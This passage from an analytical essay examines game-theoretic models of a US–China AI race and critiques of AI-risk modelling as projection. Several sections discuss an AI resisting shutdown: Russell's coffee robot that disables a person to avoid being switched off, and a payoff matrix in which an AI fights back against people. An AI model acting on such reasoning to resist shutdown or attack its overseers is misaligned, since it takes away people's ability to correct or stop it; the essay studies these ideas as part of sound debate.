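This can happen in a stag hunt. In the running example with a 20% risk of losing control, a country should pause only if it is at least 44% sure that its rival will pause. Suppose both countries start out 60% sure, and a false report then lowers American confidence to 40%. The United States starts to race by subsidizing data centers, restricting exports and promising to win. Suppose also that a country planning to race would take such steps 90% of the time, and a country willing to pause would take them 30% of the time for ordinary economic reasons. A country that sees its rival take these steps should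 therefore cut its odds that the rival will pause to a third of what they were.

| What happens | US confidence that China will pause | Chinese confidence that the US will pause |
|---|---|---|
| Before the report | 60% | 60% |
| A false report says China is racing | 40% | 60% |
| China sees the US response | 40% | 33% |
| The US sees China's response | 18% | 33% |

Both countries now race, although both would still prefer a mutual pause. To raise American confidence back to 44%, China would have to do something that a country willing to pause is 3.6 times as likely to do as a country set on racing. Allowing inspections of its data centers might qualify, but agreeing to an incident channel probably would not, since either kind of country might agree to one.

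At these levels of confidence, the false report changes the outcome only if the risk is between about 16% and 22%. Below that range, both countries would have raced anyway, and above it, the United States would have kept pausing despite the report. Races that start by mistake are therefore most likely when the danger is large enough to make a pause attractive but too small to outweigh distrust.

Advocates of racing usually claim that China would race whatever the United States did, according to *Counter considerations on AI arms races*. If so, American restraint would achieve nothing. But suppose the United States is unsure whether China is set on racing or would copy the American choice. On the same payoffs, a public pause is worth −2.6 if China is set on racing and 0 if China copies it, while racing is worth −1.8 either way. The United States should therefore pause unless it is more than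 69% sure that China is set on racing. That threshold would fall to 56% if China could not see and copy the American choice.

Recent events resemble this process. According to *U.S. Technological Containment and the Rise of China's Open AI Ecosystem* (2026), American controls led DeepSeek to train its V3 and R1 models on H800 chips, which Nvidia had designed to comply with those controls. After R1 appeared in January 2025, Sacks said it showed that the race was very competitive and that Trump had been right to revoke Biden's executive order on AI. When the Action Plan came out that July, a Chinese participant at a meeting in Shanghai said its opening line made life very hard for people in China who were arguing for safety rules. Rhodium Group's *The Real Stakes of the AI Race* calls the exchange of controls and countermeasures a snowball effect.

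The order of events doesn't prove that each caused the next. DeepSeek would have wanted a good model even if there had been no controls, and many American companies wanted less regulation before they had heard of DeepSeek. The remark in Shanghai is the most direct evidence that talk of a race affects Chinese policy, but it is one person's account.

### The German bomb and the missile gap

In 1939, physicists who had fled Europe warned President Roosevelt that Germany might build an atomic bomb, and fear of a German lead drove the early American effort. Germany had a uranium project, but in 1942 its army decided that a bomb would come too late to affect the war. By the end of 1944, Allied investigators had found papers showing that Germany was far from building a bomb. The physicist Joseph Rotblat left the American project when he learned this. Almost everyone else stayed, and the United States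 used the bomb on Japan.

Germany never responded to the American atomic bomb program, because it didn't know how large the program was. But America's mistake about Germany helped start a race with the Soviet Union. In 1942 the physicist Georgy Flyorov warned Stalin that Western scientists had stopped publishing on nuclear fission, which suggested secret work on a weapon, and Soviet spies supplied the details.

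The supposed missile gap of the late 1950s is closer to the example in the table. The Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev boasted that his factories were turning out missiles like sausages. The US Air Force, which would operate any new American missiles, gave some of the highest estimates of the Soviet force, and John F. Kennedy campaigned on the gap in 1960. In 1961, as Emery-Xu and colleagues recount, it emerged that the United States had ten times as many long-range missiles as the Soviet Union. The United States still went on to deploy 1,000 Minuteman missiles. The Soviet Union put missiles in Cuba in 1962, partly to make up for this shortfall, and by 1970 it had more long-range land-based missiles than the United States.

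Soviet leaders might have built a large force anyway. But in both episodes, the Americans continued after they learned they had been wrong. The stag hunt doesn't predict this if only beliefs about the rival matter. By then, the projects had acquired budgets, staff and supporters. This suggests that correcting a false belief works best before a government has invested much in projects based on it.

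Governments can also underestimate a rival's progress. In 1949, American intelligence thought the Soviet Union would most likely test its first atomic bomb in 1953, but the test came in August 1949.

### Who gains from talk of a race

Rendall and colleagues compare the AI industry's lobbying to earlier cases in which groups that had privileged information and stood to gain from competitive policies exaggerated foreign threats. In *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, Abiri (2025) examines the claim that a country must give up safety rules to win, which he calls the Regulation Sacrifice. He thinks the claim persists because companies want freedom from oversight and politicians want a simple story. Supporters of a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws, for example, warned that the United States would otherwise lose to China. The House of Representatives passed the moratorium in May 2025, but it never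 became law.

Transformer gives more examples. The venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz paid for a website claiming that a California bill on safety testing would let China take the lead. OpenAI's comments on the Action Plan mentioned China more than 30 times, including in its request for looser copyright rules. As early as 2017, Altman told US intelligence officials that China had started an "AGI Manhattan Project" and that OpenAI needed billions in government funding to keep up. One official concluded that this was a sales pitch.

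Military suppliers also have an interest in the race story. AI Now Institute's *AI Arms Race 2.0* describes it as helping American AI firms win government patronage. Khlaaf and West (2025), in *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security*, argue that AI companies use that story to justify weaker safety standards for military AI than engineers set for nuclear technology during the Cold War.

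Abiri's main argument, which doesn't depend on anyone's motives, is that the Regulation Sacrifice requires three false assumptions: that leads last, that regulation seriously slows innovation, and that going faster without safeguards makes a country more secure. On the first, he notes that the performance gap between American and Chinese systems fell from 9% to 2% in 13 months. If he is right on all three, deregulating alone gains a country nothing, and keeping safety rules is the dominant strategy whatever its rival does.

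Abiri's figures could also support his opponents, because if the gap is only 2%, even a rule that delays American developers by a few months could put China ahead. He can answer that China's lead wouldn't last either, but that answer fails if automated AI research eventually makes leads grow.

### Planning for what China could do

People who profit from a claim can still be right. Alexandr Wang, whose company Scale AI won a defense deal worth $249 million in 2022, told a House subcommittee that China was spending three times as much on AI as the United States. Comparing the two countries' budgets would test his claim. There are also interests on several sides of the debate. Nvidia, which wants to sell chips to China, calls export controls misguided. Transformer discloses that its main funder, formerly called Open Philanthropy, also funded two of the research groups that appear to have shaped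 the Biden administration's thinking on China.

A more serious reply to Ó hÉigeartaigh is that states have to plan for what a rival could do as well as what it says it wants. China already has capable developers and could replace the AI+ Initiative with a national superintelligence program in a few months. In the running example, the United States would need to be 71% sure of Chinese restraint before pausing if defeat meant subjection, compared with 44% if it meant a lost market.

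But Chinese planners can reason the same way. They see American companies spending hundreds of billions of dollars on data centers and a government that promises global dominance. If each side assumes the worst about what the other could do and acts on it, they will race even if neither wants to.

Planning for China's capabilities also doesn't require racing. The United States could protect its models from theft, watch for signs that Beijing was concentrating computing power, and keep the ability to speed up if it saw them. Washington would probably get some warning, since China would need time to assemble the chips and data centers for a large state program. Whether the warning would come early enough depends on how long the program would take to close a gap of about seven months and how long the United States would need to get back to full speed.

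## Whether the models reflect their authors' fears

Critics who raise the projection objection say that people who model AI risk build their own fears or culture into their models. In psychology, projection means attributing one's own motives to somebody else, as a government may do when it assumes the worst about its rival. Critics have raised the objection against models of AI systems that seize power, models of companies and states that race, and game theory itself.

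### Intelligence and the wish to dominate

In *Thinking Does Not Imply Subjugating*, Pinker (2015) accused people who imagine AI dystopias of projecting "a parochial alpha-male psychology" onto intelligence. He argued that intelligence is the ability to find new means to a goal and does not supply the goal itself. He attributed some people's desire to conquer others to the way natural selection shaped the human brain. He found it telling that many prophets of AI never imagine a system that develops "along female lines", able to solve problems without wanting to dominate anyone.

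*Don't Fear the Terminator* (Scientific American, 2019), by the neuroscientist Anthony Zador and the AI researcher Yann LeCun, argues from biology that AI systems need not have a survival instinct. Animals evolved one along with their intelligence, but AI systems did not evolve. Zador and LeCun suggest that if we had descended from elephants, we might associate intelligence with cooperation. Female Asian elephants live in close groups without a clear hierarchy, while the males fight over mates.

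*The Illusion Of AI's Existential Risk*, a 2023 Noema essay by Richards, Agüera y Arcas and colleagues, rejects the idea that more intelligent species naturally wipe out less intelligent ones. Richards and colleagues think this view of evolution may come from our history as primates and from "patriarchal assumptions". Their main argument, which doesn't rely on psychology, is that AI systems depend on people for electricity, chips and repairs, so a superintelligence would have reason to keep people alive. In game-theoretic terms, it would gain little by attacking. They add that this argument might stop working once machines run the whole supply chain, from mines to chip factories.

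These critics all address models in which the players are AI systems. Their arguments do little to weaken models in which companies or states race, because the people who run companies and states did evolve, and some of them plainly want to win.

The usual reply is the argument from instrumental convergence. Stuart Russell put it to Zador and LeCun as a toy problem in a public exchange, which Parlons Futur reproduces in part. A robot's only goal is to fetch coffee, a person might switch it off, and the robot has a button that disables the person. If there is a 1% chance that the person will switch it off, pressing the button raises its chance of success from 99% to 100%. The best plan therefore includes pressing the button, even though the robot has no desire for power and no survival instinct.

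Russell's example refutes the claim that only a power-hungry machine would turn against people. It doesn't show that real systems will do so, because this robot has a single goal and pressing the button has no downside for it. If the robot valued the person's safety at even 5% of the value of the coffee, it would press the button only if the chance of being switched off were above 5%. *Review of Debate on Instrumental Convergence* argues that the two sides should have debated how likely a system is to learn to seek power. The Hugging Face incident is one piece of evidence on that question.

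In *Tech Prophecy and the Underappreciated Causal Power of Ideas*, Pinker separately argues that scenarios in which an AI system pursues a badly chosen goal are self-refuting, partly because they require people brilliant enough to build an all-powerful system and foolish enough to put it in charge without testing it. In the race models, this could happen without foolishness, since each developer may skip tests that all of them would prefer to run. In September 2026, Pinker conceded that he had not foreseen how recklessly AI companies would release their products, according to IT之家's *哈佛大学心理学家：渲染“AI 末日”无助于应对风险，应审慎开展安全工程*. He still maintained that the doomsday scenarios confuse intelligence with a desire for dominance.

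### Superintelligence as a startup

In *Silicon Valley Is Turning Into Its Own Worst Fear*, the science fiction writer Chiang (2017) traces the projection to business culture. He was responding to Elon Musk, who had imagined a strawberry-picking machine that wipes out humanity to maximize its production. In passages quoted in Salon's *This visionary sci-fi author sees the destruction of human civilization*, Chiang writes that this machine "does what every tech startup wishes it could do" by growing exponentially and destroying its competitors, and he concludes that Silicon Valley's capitalists have "unconsciously created a devil in their own image".

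The psychiatrist Scott Alexander replied in a 2018 post on his blog Slate Star Codex, *Maybe The Real Superintelligent AI Is Extremely Smart Computers*. He argues that anyone who looks for resemblances will find them. For example, one could say that physicists imagined stars that suck in everything around them because superstar physicists like Einstein helped science departments take resources from the humanities, yet black holes exist. Alexander says he hesitates to diagnose projection even in his own patients, since a therapist might tell a woman who thinks her husband hates their children that the hatred is really hers, and then learn that the husband is abusing them.

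Alexander also disputes Chiang's account of where the theory came from. He credits the theory to Nick Bostrom, an Oxford professor, and Eliezer Yudkowsky, who he thinks was living in Chicago at the time. He says philosophers and scientists took it up before Silicon Valley's tycoons did.

Some of Alexander's readers complained that he had given no reason to think AI is dangerous. He answered that he would respond to an argument about AI itself if Chiang ever made one. A commenter pointed out that Chiang had, by arguing that superintelligence is so poorly defined that it could just as well be a mathematician absorbed in obscure theorems. Another commenter replied that, as such a mathematician, he would turn other people's atoms into extra brain to prove better theorems if he had the power.

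Other readers thought the essay was about capitalism and that Alexander had missed the point. Chiang's later remarks support this reading. According to the University of Notre Dame's *Ted Chiang Publishes Article in New Yorker, Appears on Ezra Klein Show*, he said that most fears about technology are best understood as fears about how capitalism will use it.

Chiang's essay can be read as supporting some of the race models. The developers in the model by Armstrong and colleagues give up safety to beat their competitors, which is how Chiang thinks technology companies behave. A modeler who gives these motives to a company isn't projecting. The charge of projection is stronger if the modeler gives a startup's motives to a government, for instance by assuming that Beijing wants to win outright when its plans mostly describe spreading AI through industry.

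### From parlor games to nuclear strategy

Game theory is older than the atomic bomb. The mathematician John von Neumann published his first theorem about parlor games in 1928, and his book with the economist Oskar Morgenstern appeared in 1944. The link to nuclear strategy came later, much of it through RAND, which then worked mainly for the US Air Force. Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher devised the prisoner's dilemma there in 1950 and had two colleagues play it 100 times. Both players cooperated in 60 of the rounds, so the theory's users had early evidence that people don't always defect.

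Von Neumann had lived under Hungary's short-lived communist government in 1919, and he told a US Senate committee in 1955 that he was violently opposed to Marxism. Around 1950 he favored attacking the Soviet Union before it could build up a nuclear arsenal. Suppose, for illustration, that a war now would do the United States 10 units of harm and a war ten years later would do it 40. Attacking now is better only if the chance of a later war is above 25%. Von Neumann reportedly thought war was inevitable. His fear may well have influenced that estimate, but game theory did not require it. Thomas Schelling used the same theory to argue for arms control.

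The mathematical psychologist Anatol Rapoport made a similar distinction in his 1964 book *Strategy and Conscience*. He thought nuclear strategists put numbers on things nobody could measure, took the enemy's hostility for granted and left conscience out of their calculations. But he valued game theory itself. He ran many experiments on the prisoner's dilemma, and his entry, tit for tat, later won Axelrod's computer tournament. In *Deadly Logic* (1966), the political scientist Philip Green argued that deterrence theorists presented political judgments as if they were science.

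*How Reason Almost Lost Its Mind* (2013), by Paul Erickson and five other historians, describes how Cold War social scientists tried to replace judgment with rules that a machine could follow. Sonja Amadae's *Prisoners of Reason* (2015) argues that people learned from the prisoner's dilemma to treat markets and politics as contests between strategic opponents.

Amadae has since extended her criticism to the AI race. The Center for Humane Technology's *The World That Game Theory Built* summarizes an interview in which she disputes three assumptions she attributes to game theory: that scarcity is the source of all value, that people are strategic competitors by nature, and that nobody can refuse to play. She counters the first with friendship and love, which people can share without having less of them. She counters the second with her students in Finland, who cooperate when she teaches them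 the prisoner's dilemma.

A reader commented that the article was "totally wrong" because game theory does not prescribe defection. The reader is right about the mathematics. Payoffs can include friendship, and mutual cooperation is an equilibrium in a stag hunt. Amadae's own solution is to ask whether you would cooperate if the other person had already done so, which amounts to asking whether the game is a stag hunt or a prisoner's dilemma. Her criticism therefore applies best to people who choose the prisoner's dilemma without asking that question.

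Cobben and colleagues write that the standard games "map directly onto" safety problems, and they assign capability races to the prisoner's dilemma. In their story about autonomous weapons, the defense minister describes accepting limits while the rival speeds up as "by far my worst case". They ranked that outcome last because the prisoner's dilemma requires it to have the lowest payoff. They were following a convention that they trace to Schelling and Axelrod, and don't seem to have chosen the ranking out of fear.

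The nuclear comparison also remains popular. Root's RAND paper, *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (2026), cites game theory's role in nuclear strategy as a reason to apply it to a race between the United States and China. Kluth's *The AI panic needs some nuclear metaphors* moves from the prisoner's dilemma to chicken and to Schelling's image of two enemies holding matches in a room full of gasoline. A critical post, *The Jackpot Jinx or Why Superintelligence Strategy Is Wrong*, likens the reasoning behind Hendrycks and his co-authors' deterrence proposal to von Neumann's arguments about what to do before the Soviet Union had the bomb.

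Amadae also worries that assuming an AI arms race and programming AI systems as strategic players will reinforce each other. *Children of War* likewise asks whether a Cold War mindset could turn AI systems into "cold warriors". A little evidence supports this concern. The language models that Cobben and colleagues tested defected more often when given bare payoffs instead of a story.

### What the objection has to prove

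The projection objection combines four claims, and each needs its own evidence.

| Claim | Evidence it needs |
|---|---|
| The models came from fear | A history that connects a model to a particular fear |
| Their authors would believe them whether or not they were true | Cases in which the authors ignored evidence against them |
| Fear chose the payoffs | A payoff with no other support, and another reasonable value that changes the conclusion |
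| The models serve their promoters | Signs that people's support for a model follows their interests |

The history partly supports the claim that these models grew out of fear. Von Neumann's theorem about parlor games owed nothing to the Cold War, but Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman wrote their report for an Oxford institute that studied threats to humanity's future, and worry about AI was clearly one of their reasons. That motive has no bearing on whether their equations describe a race correctly.

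Fear can also draw attention to a real danger. Amadae praises *The Day After*, a 1983 film about nuclear war, because President Reagan said it had changed his thinking. Over 100 million Americans watched the film, and on her account it frightened people into seeing that cooperation was rational. She can't consistently treat fear as a reason to distrust conclusions that favor racing but not those that favor restraint.

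### Beliefs that evidence cannot change

A belief's origin in fear matters more if no evidence would change the belief. Palladium's *The Lifecycle of an Apocalypse* (2026) suggests that something like this is true of society as a whole. People have expected technology to destroy civilization through nuclear war, pollution, overpopulation, global warming and now AI, but civilization has survived so far. The article finds no popular fears of this kind during the early Industrial Revolution, so it treats them as a modern pattern that needs explaining.

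This record is a reason for caution about the next prediction. It is weaker evidence than it looks, though, because nobody would be around to write about a prediction that had come true, and because some warnings led people to reduce the danger. Palladium grants that each prediction has its own reasoning, which we should judge separately. A pattern across society also doesn't show that any particular modeler ignores evidence. *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma* reports that its author expected the harmony game to play a bigger role when he began writing, then found that it arises in his model only if catastrophe is certain. This is a small example of a modeler giving up an expectation when the calculation went against it.

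Optimists can fail the same test. In *There's ZERO Chance of AI Doom By 2050*, Shapira interviews Prakash Narayanan, a podcast host with almost 20 years in investment banking and private equity. Narayanan expects AI systems to be improving themselves within a year, yet he puts the probability of doom by 2050 at "literally zero". No evidence can move someone who starts at zero, whereas someone who starts at 1% should move to about 17% after seeing evidence that is 20 times as likely if the danger is real as if it is not. When Shapira asked whether an incident far more shocking than the attack on Hugging Face could change his mind, Narayanan said he ruled out human extinction completely.

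Pinker does respond to evidence. In *An Open Letter To Steven Pinker On AI*, Alexander lists several occasions on which Pinker doubted that language models would improve much. In 2022, for example, models couldn't work out that two trophies and one more make three, and Pinker guessed that larger models would keep making such mistakes. GPT-4 solved the problem easily. Alexander is an opponent who chose his own examples, but Pinker has since admitted that he underestimated these models.

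It is easy to attribute any of these people's views to their background, so if such explanations counted as evidence, they would count against every side. Pinker has written books about human progress, so perhaps he can't bear to think that it might end. Narayanan worked in finance, so perhaps he sees markets everywhere. Alexander jokes that Chiang, a science fiction writer, naturally sees other people as peddling science fiction.

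### Changing the disputed payoff

The claim that the payoffs reflect fear is the easiest to test, because anyone can change a payoff and solve the game again. Salib and Goldstein's matrix for people and AI systems is well suited to testing Pinker's objection. If the AI system has no wish to dominate, attacking alone might be worth only 2,500 to it instead of 5,000, less than the 3,000 it gets from peace.

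Mutual attack is still the only equilibrium. People still gain by attacking, whatever the system does, and a system under attack still gets 1,000 by fighting back and 0 by doing nothing. The result changes if the system also doesn't mind being shut down. If doing nothing under attack is worth 2,000 to it, it never fights, and people can switch it off without a war. The result therefore depends much more on what a system loses by being shut down than on the alpha-male payoff. Russell's coffee robot shows how a system could lose something by being shut down even if it has no instinct for survival.

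The essay that calls the AI race a stag hunt offers a similar test for states and companies. In its model, where winning is worth W and losing control costs D, the loser of a race loses as much as the winner gains. If defeat instead costs a separate amount L, two of the payoffs become

P = (1 − q)(W − L)/2 − qD

S = −(1 − q)L − qD

The test starts from a case where racing is the dominant strategy, with q = 5%, D = 9, W = 1 and L = 1. Each other row changes one number to match a different critic's view.

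| Change | Races alone (T) | Both pause (R) | Both race (P) | Pauses alone (S) | Game |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.50 | 0 | −0.45 | −1.40 | Prisoner's dilemma |
| AI almost never escapes control (q = 0.1%) | 0.99 | 0 | −0.01 | −1.01 | Prisoner's dilemma |
| Defeat does no harm (L = 0) | 0.50 | 0 | 0.03 | −0.45 | Deadlock |
| Winning is worth a tenth as much (W = 0.1) | −0.36 | 0 | −0.88 | −1.40 | Stag hunt |

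A critic like Pinker, who thinks AI systems are very unlikely to take over, would choose the second row, but racing is still dominant there. Somebody who thinks fear of China is a relic of the Cold War would choose the third. Racing is dominant there too, and the players prefer mutual racing to a mutual pause because they have little to lose. Only the last row has no dominant strategy. It fits the view of Amadae, who thinks competition has little to do with most of what people value. Even then, pausing is the better choice only if a player is at least about 60% sure that its rival will pause.

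In this model, the conclusion that rivals must race depends on how much the players want to win, not on the author's fear of AI or of defeat. The fear of AI supports the opposite conclusion, because the essay's case for an agreement works only if q is high enough. A critic who dismisses that fear has to give up this argument for restraint, even if W is also lower. With q at 0.1% and W at 0.1, the game is again a prisoner's dilemma, though the players have less to gain by racing.

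People who share the fear also choose different payoffs. One of the essay's readers suggested that W could be as large as D or larger, since the winner might be able to use the resources of the reachable universe. If W were twice D, the game would become a stag hunt only above a risk of 67%. Grace (2026), in *AI as a Trojan horse race*, argues that going fast is not clearly good for a developer "even selfishly". If fear determined the payoffs, people who were equally worried about AI would presumably agree more about them.

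### Who benefits from the models

Some people who promote the race story gain from it. Transformer reports that Alexandr Wang of Scale AI ran a full-page newspaper advertisement headed "America Must Win the AI War" the day after he attended Trump's 2025 inauguration. GZERO Media's *AI will kill us all. Or it won't* argues that AI companies can also gain from warnings of catastrophe. Anthropic and OpenAI were preparing to sell shares, so it helped them if their models sounded all-powerful, and a slower pace would suit companies struggling to finance and build data centers. The article accepts that the executives also have some legitimate concern.

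To show that interests explain the models, a critic would need cases in which support for a model appeared or disappeared along with the interest. Armstrong and colleagues wrote the earliest race model in 2013, before OpenAI or Anthropic existed, so those companies' interests can't explain it. Self-interest also doesn't easily explain the case of Jacob Coxon, an engineer who publicly resigned from Anthropic in September 2026 because he thought AI companies were gambling with people's lives. Interests probably do more to explain which models become famous. A company that wants fewer rules can cite the prisoner's dilemma, and one that wants its rivals to slow down can cite the stag hunt. Either company could use the essay's formula, depending on the value of q.

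Breakthrough Journal's *p(Doom) Is Stupid* comes from two skeptics of AI doom who are tired of arguments about motives. They note that when AI developers express the most extreme concern, some people take it as proof that the danger is real and others as proof that the companies want to cut their spending. They think such arguments have crowded out careful study of how a catastrophe would happen.

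### The strongest version

The strongest version of the objection is that a modeler chose an important payoff without evidence and that another reasonable value would reverse the conclusion. A critic can make this argument without knowing what the modeler feels, and a defender can answer it with evidence about the payoff. Rapoport's complaint about invented numbers was similar, as is Pinker's remark, reproduced in Marginal Revolution's *Steven Pinker on existential risk* (2023), that people who worry about AI build a chain of abstract reasoning out of "one dubious assumption after another". If the race argument's four premises were independent and each had an 80% chance of being true, the chance that all four were true would be only 41%.

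Psychology may still help a critic decide which payoffs to check first. Modelers who lack measurements will probably fall back on motives they know, and these guesses are most likely to be wrong when the player is least like the modeler. An American who assumes that the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic badly want to win is guessing about people from a similar culture who openly say they are racing. Much less evidence supports the same guess about Chinese officials. Human motives are no guide to how an AI system will behave, so a modeler who expects it to resist shutdown needs an argument like Russell's, which starts from the system's task.
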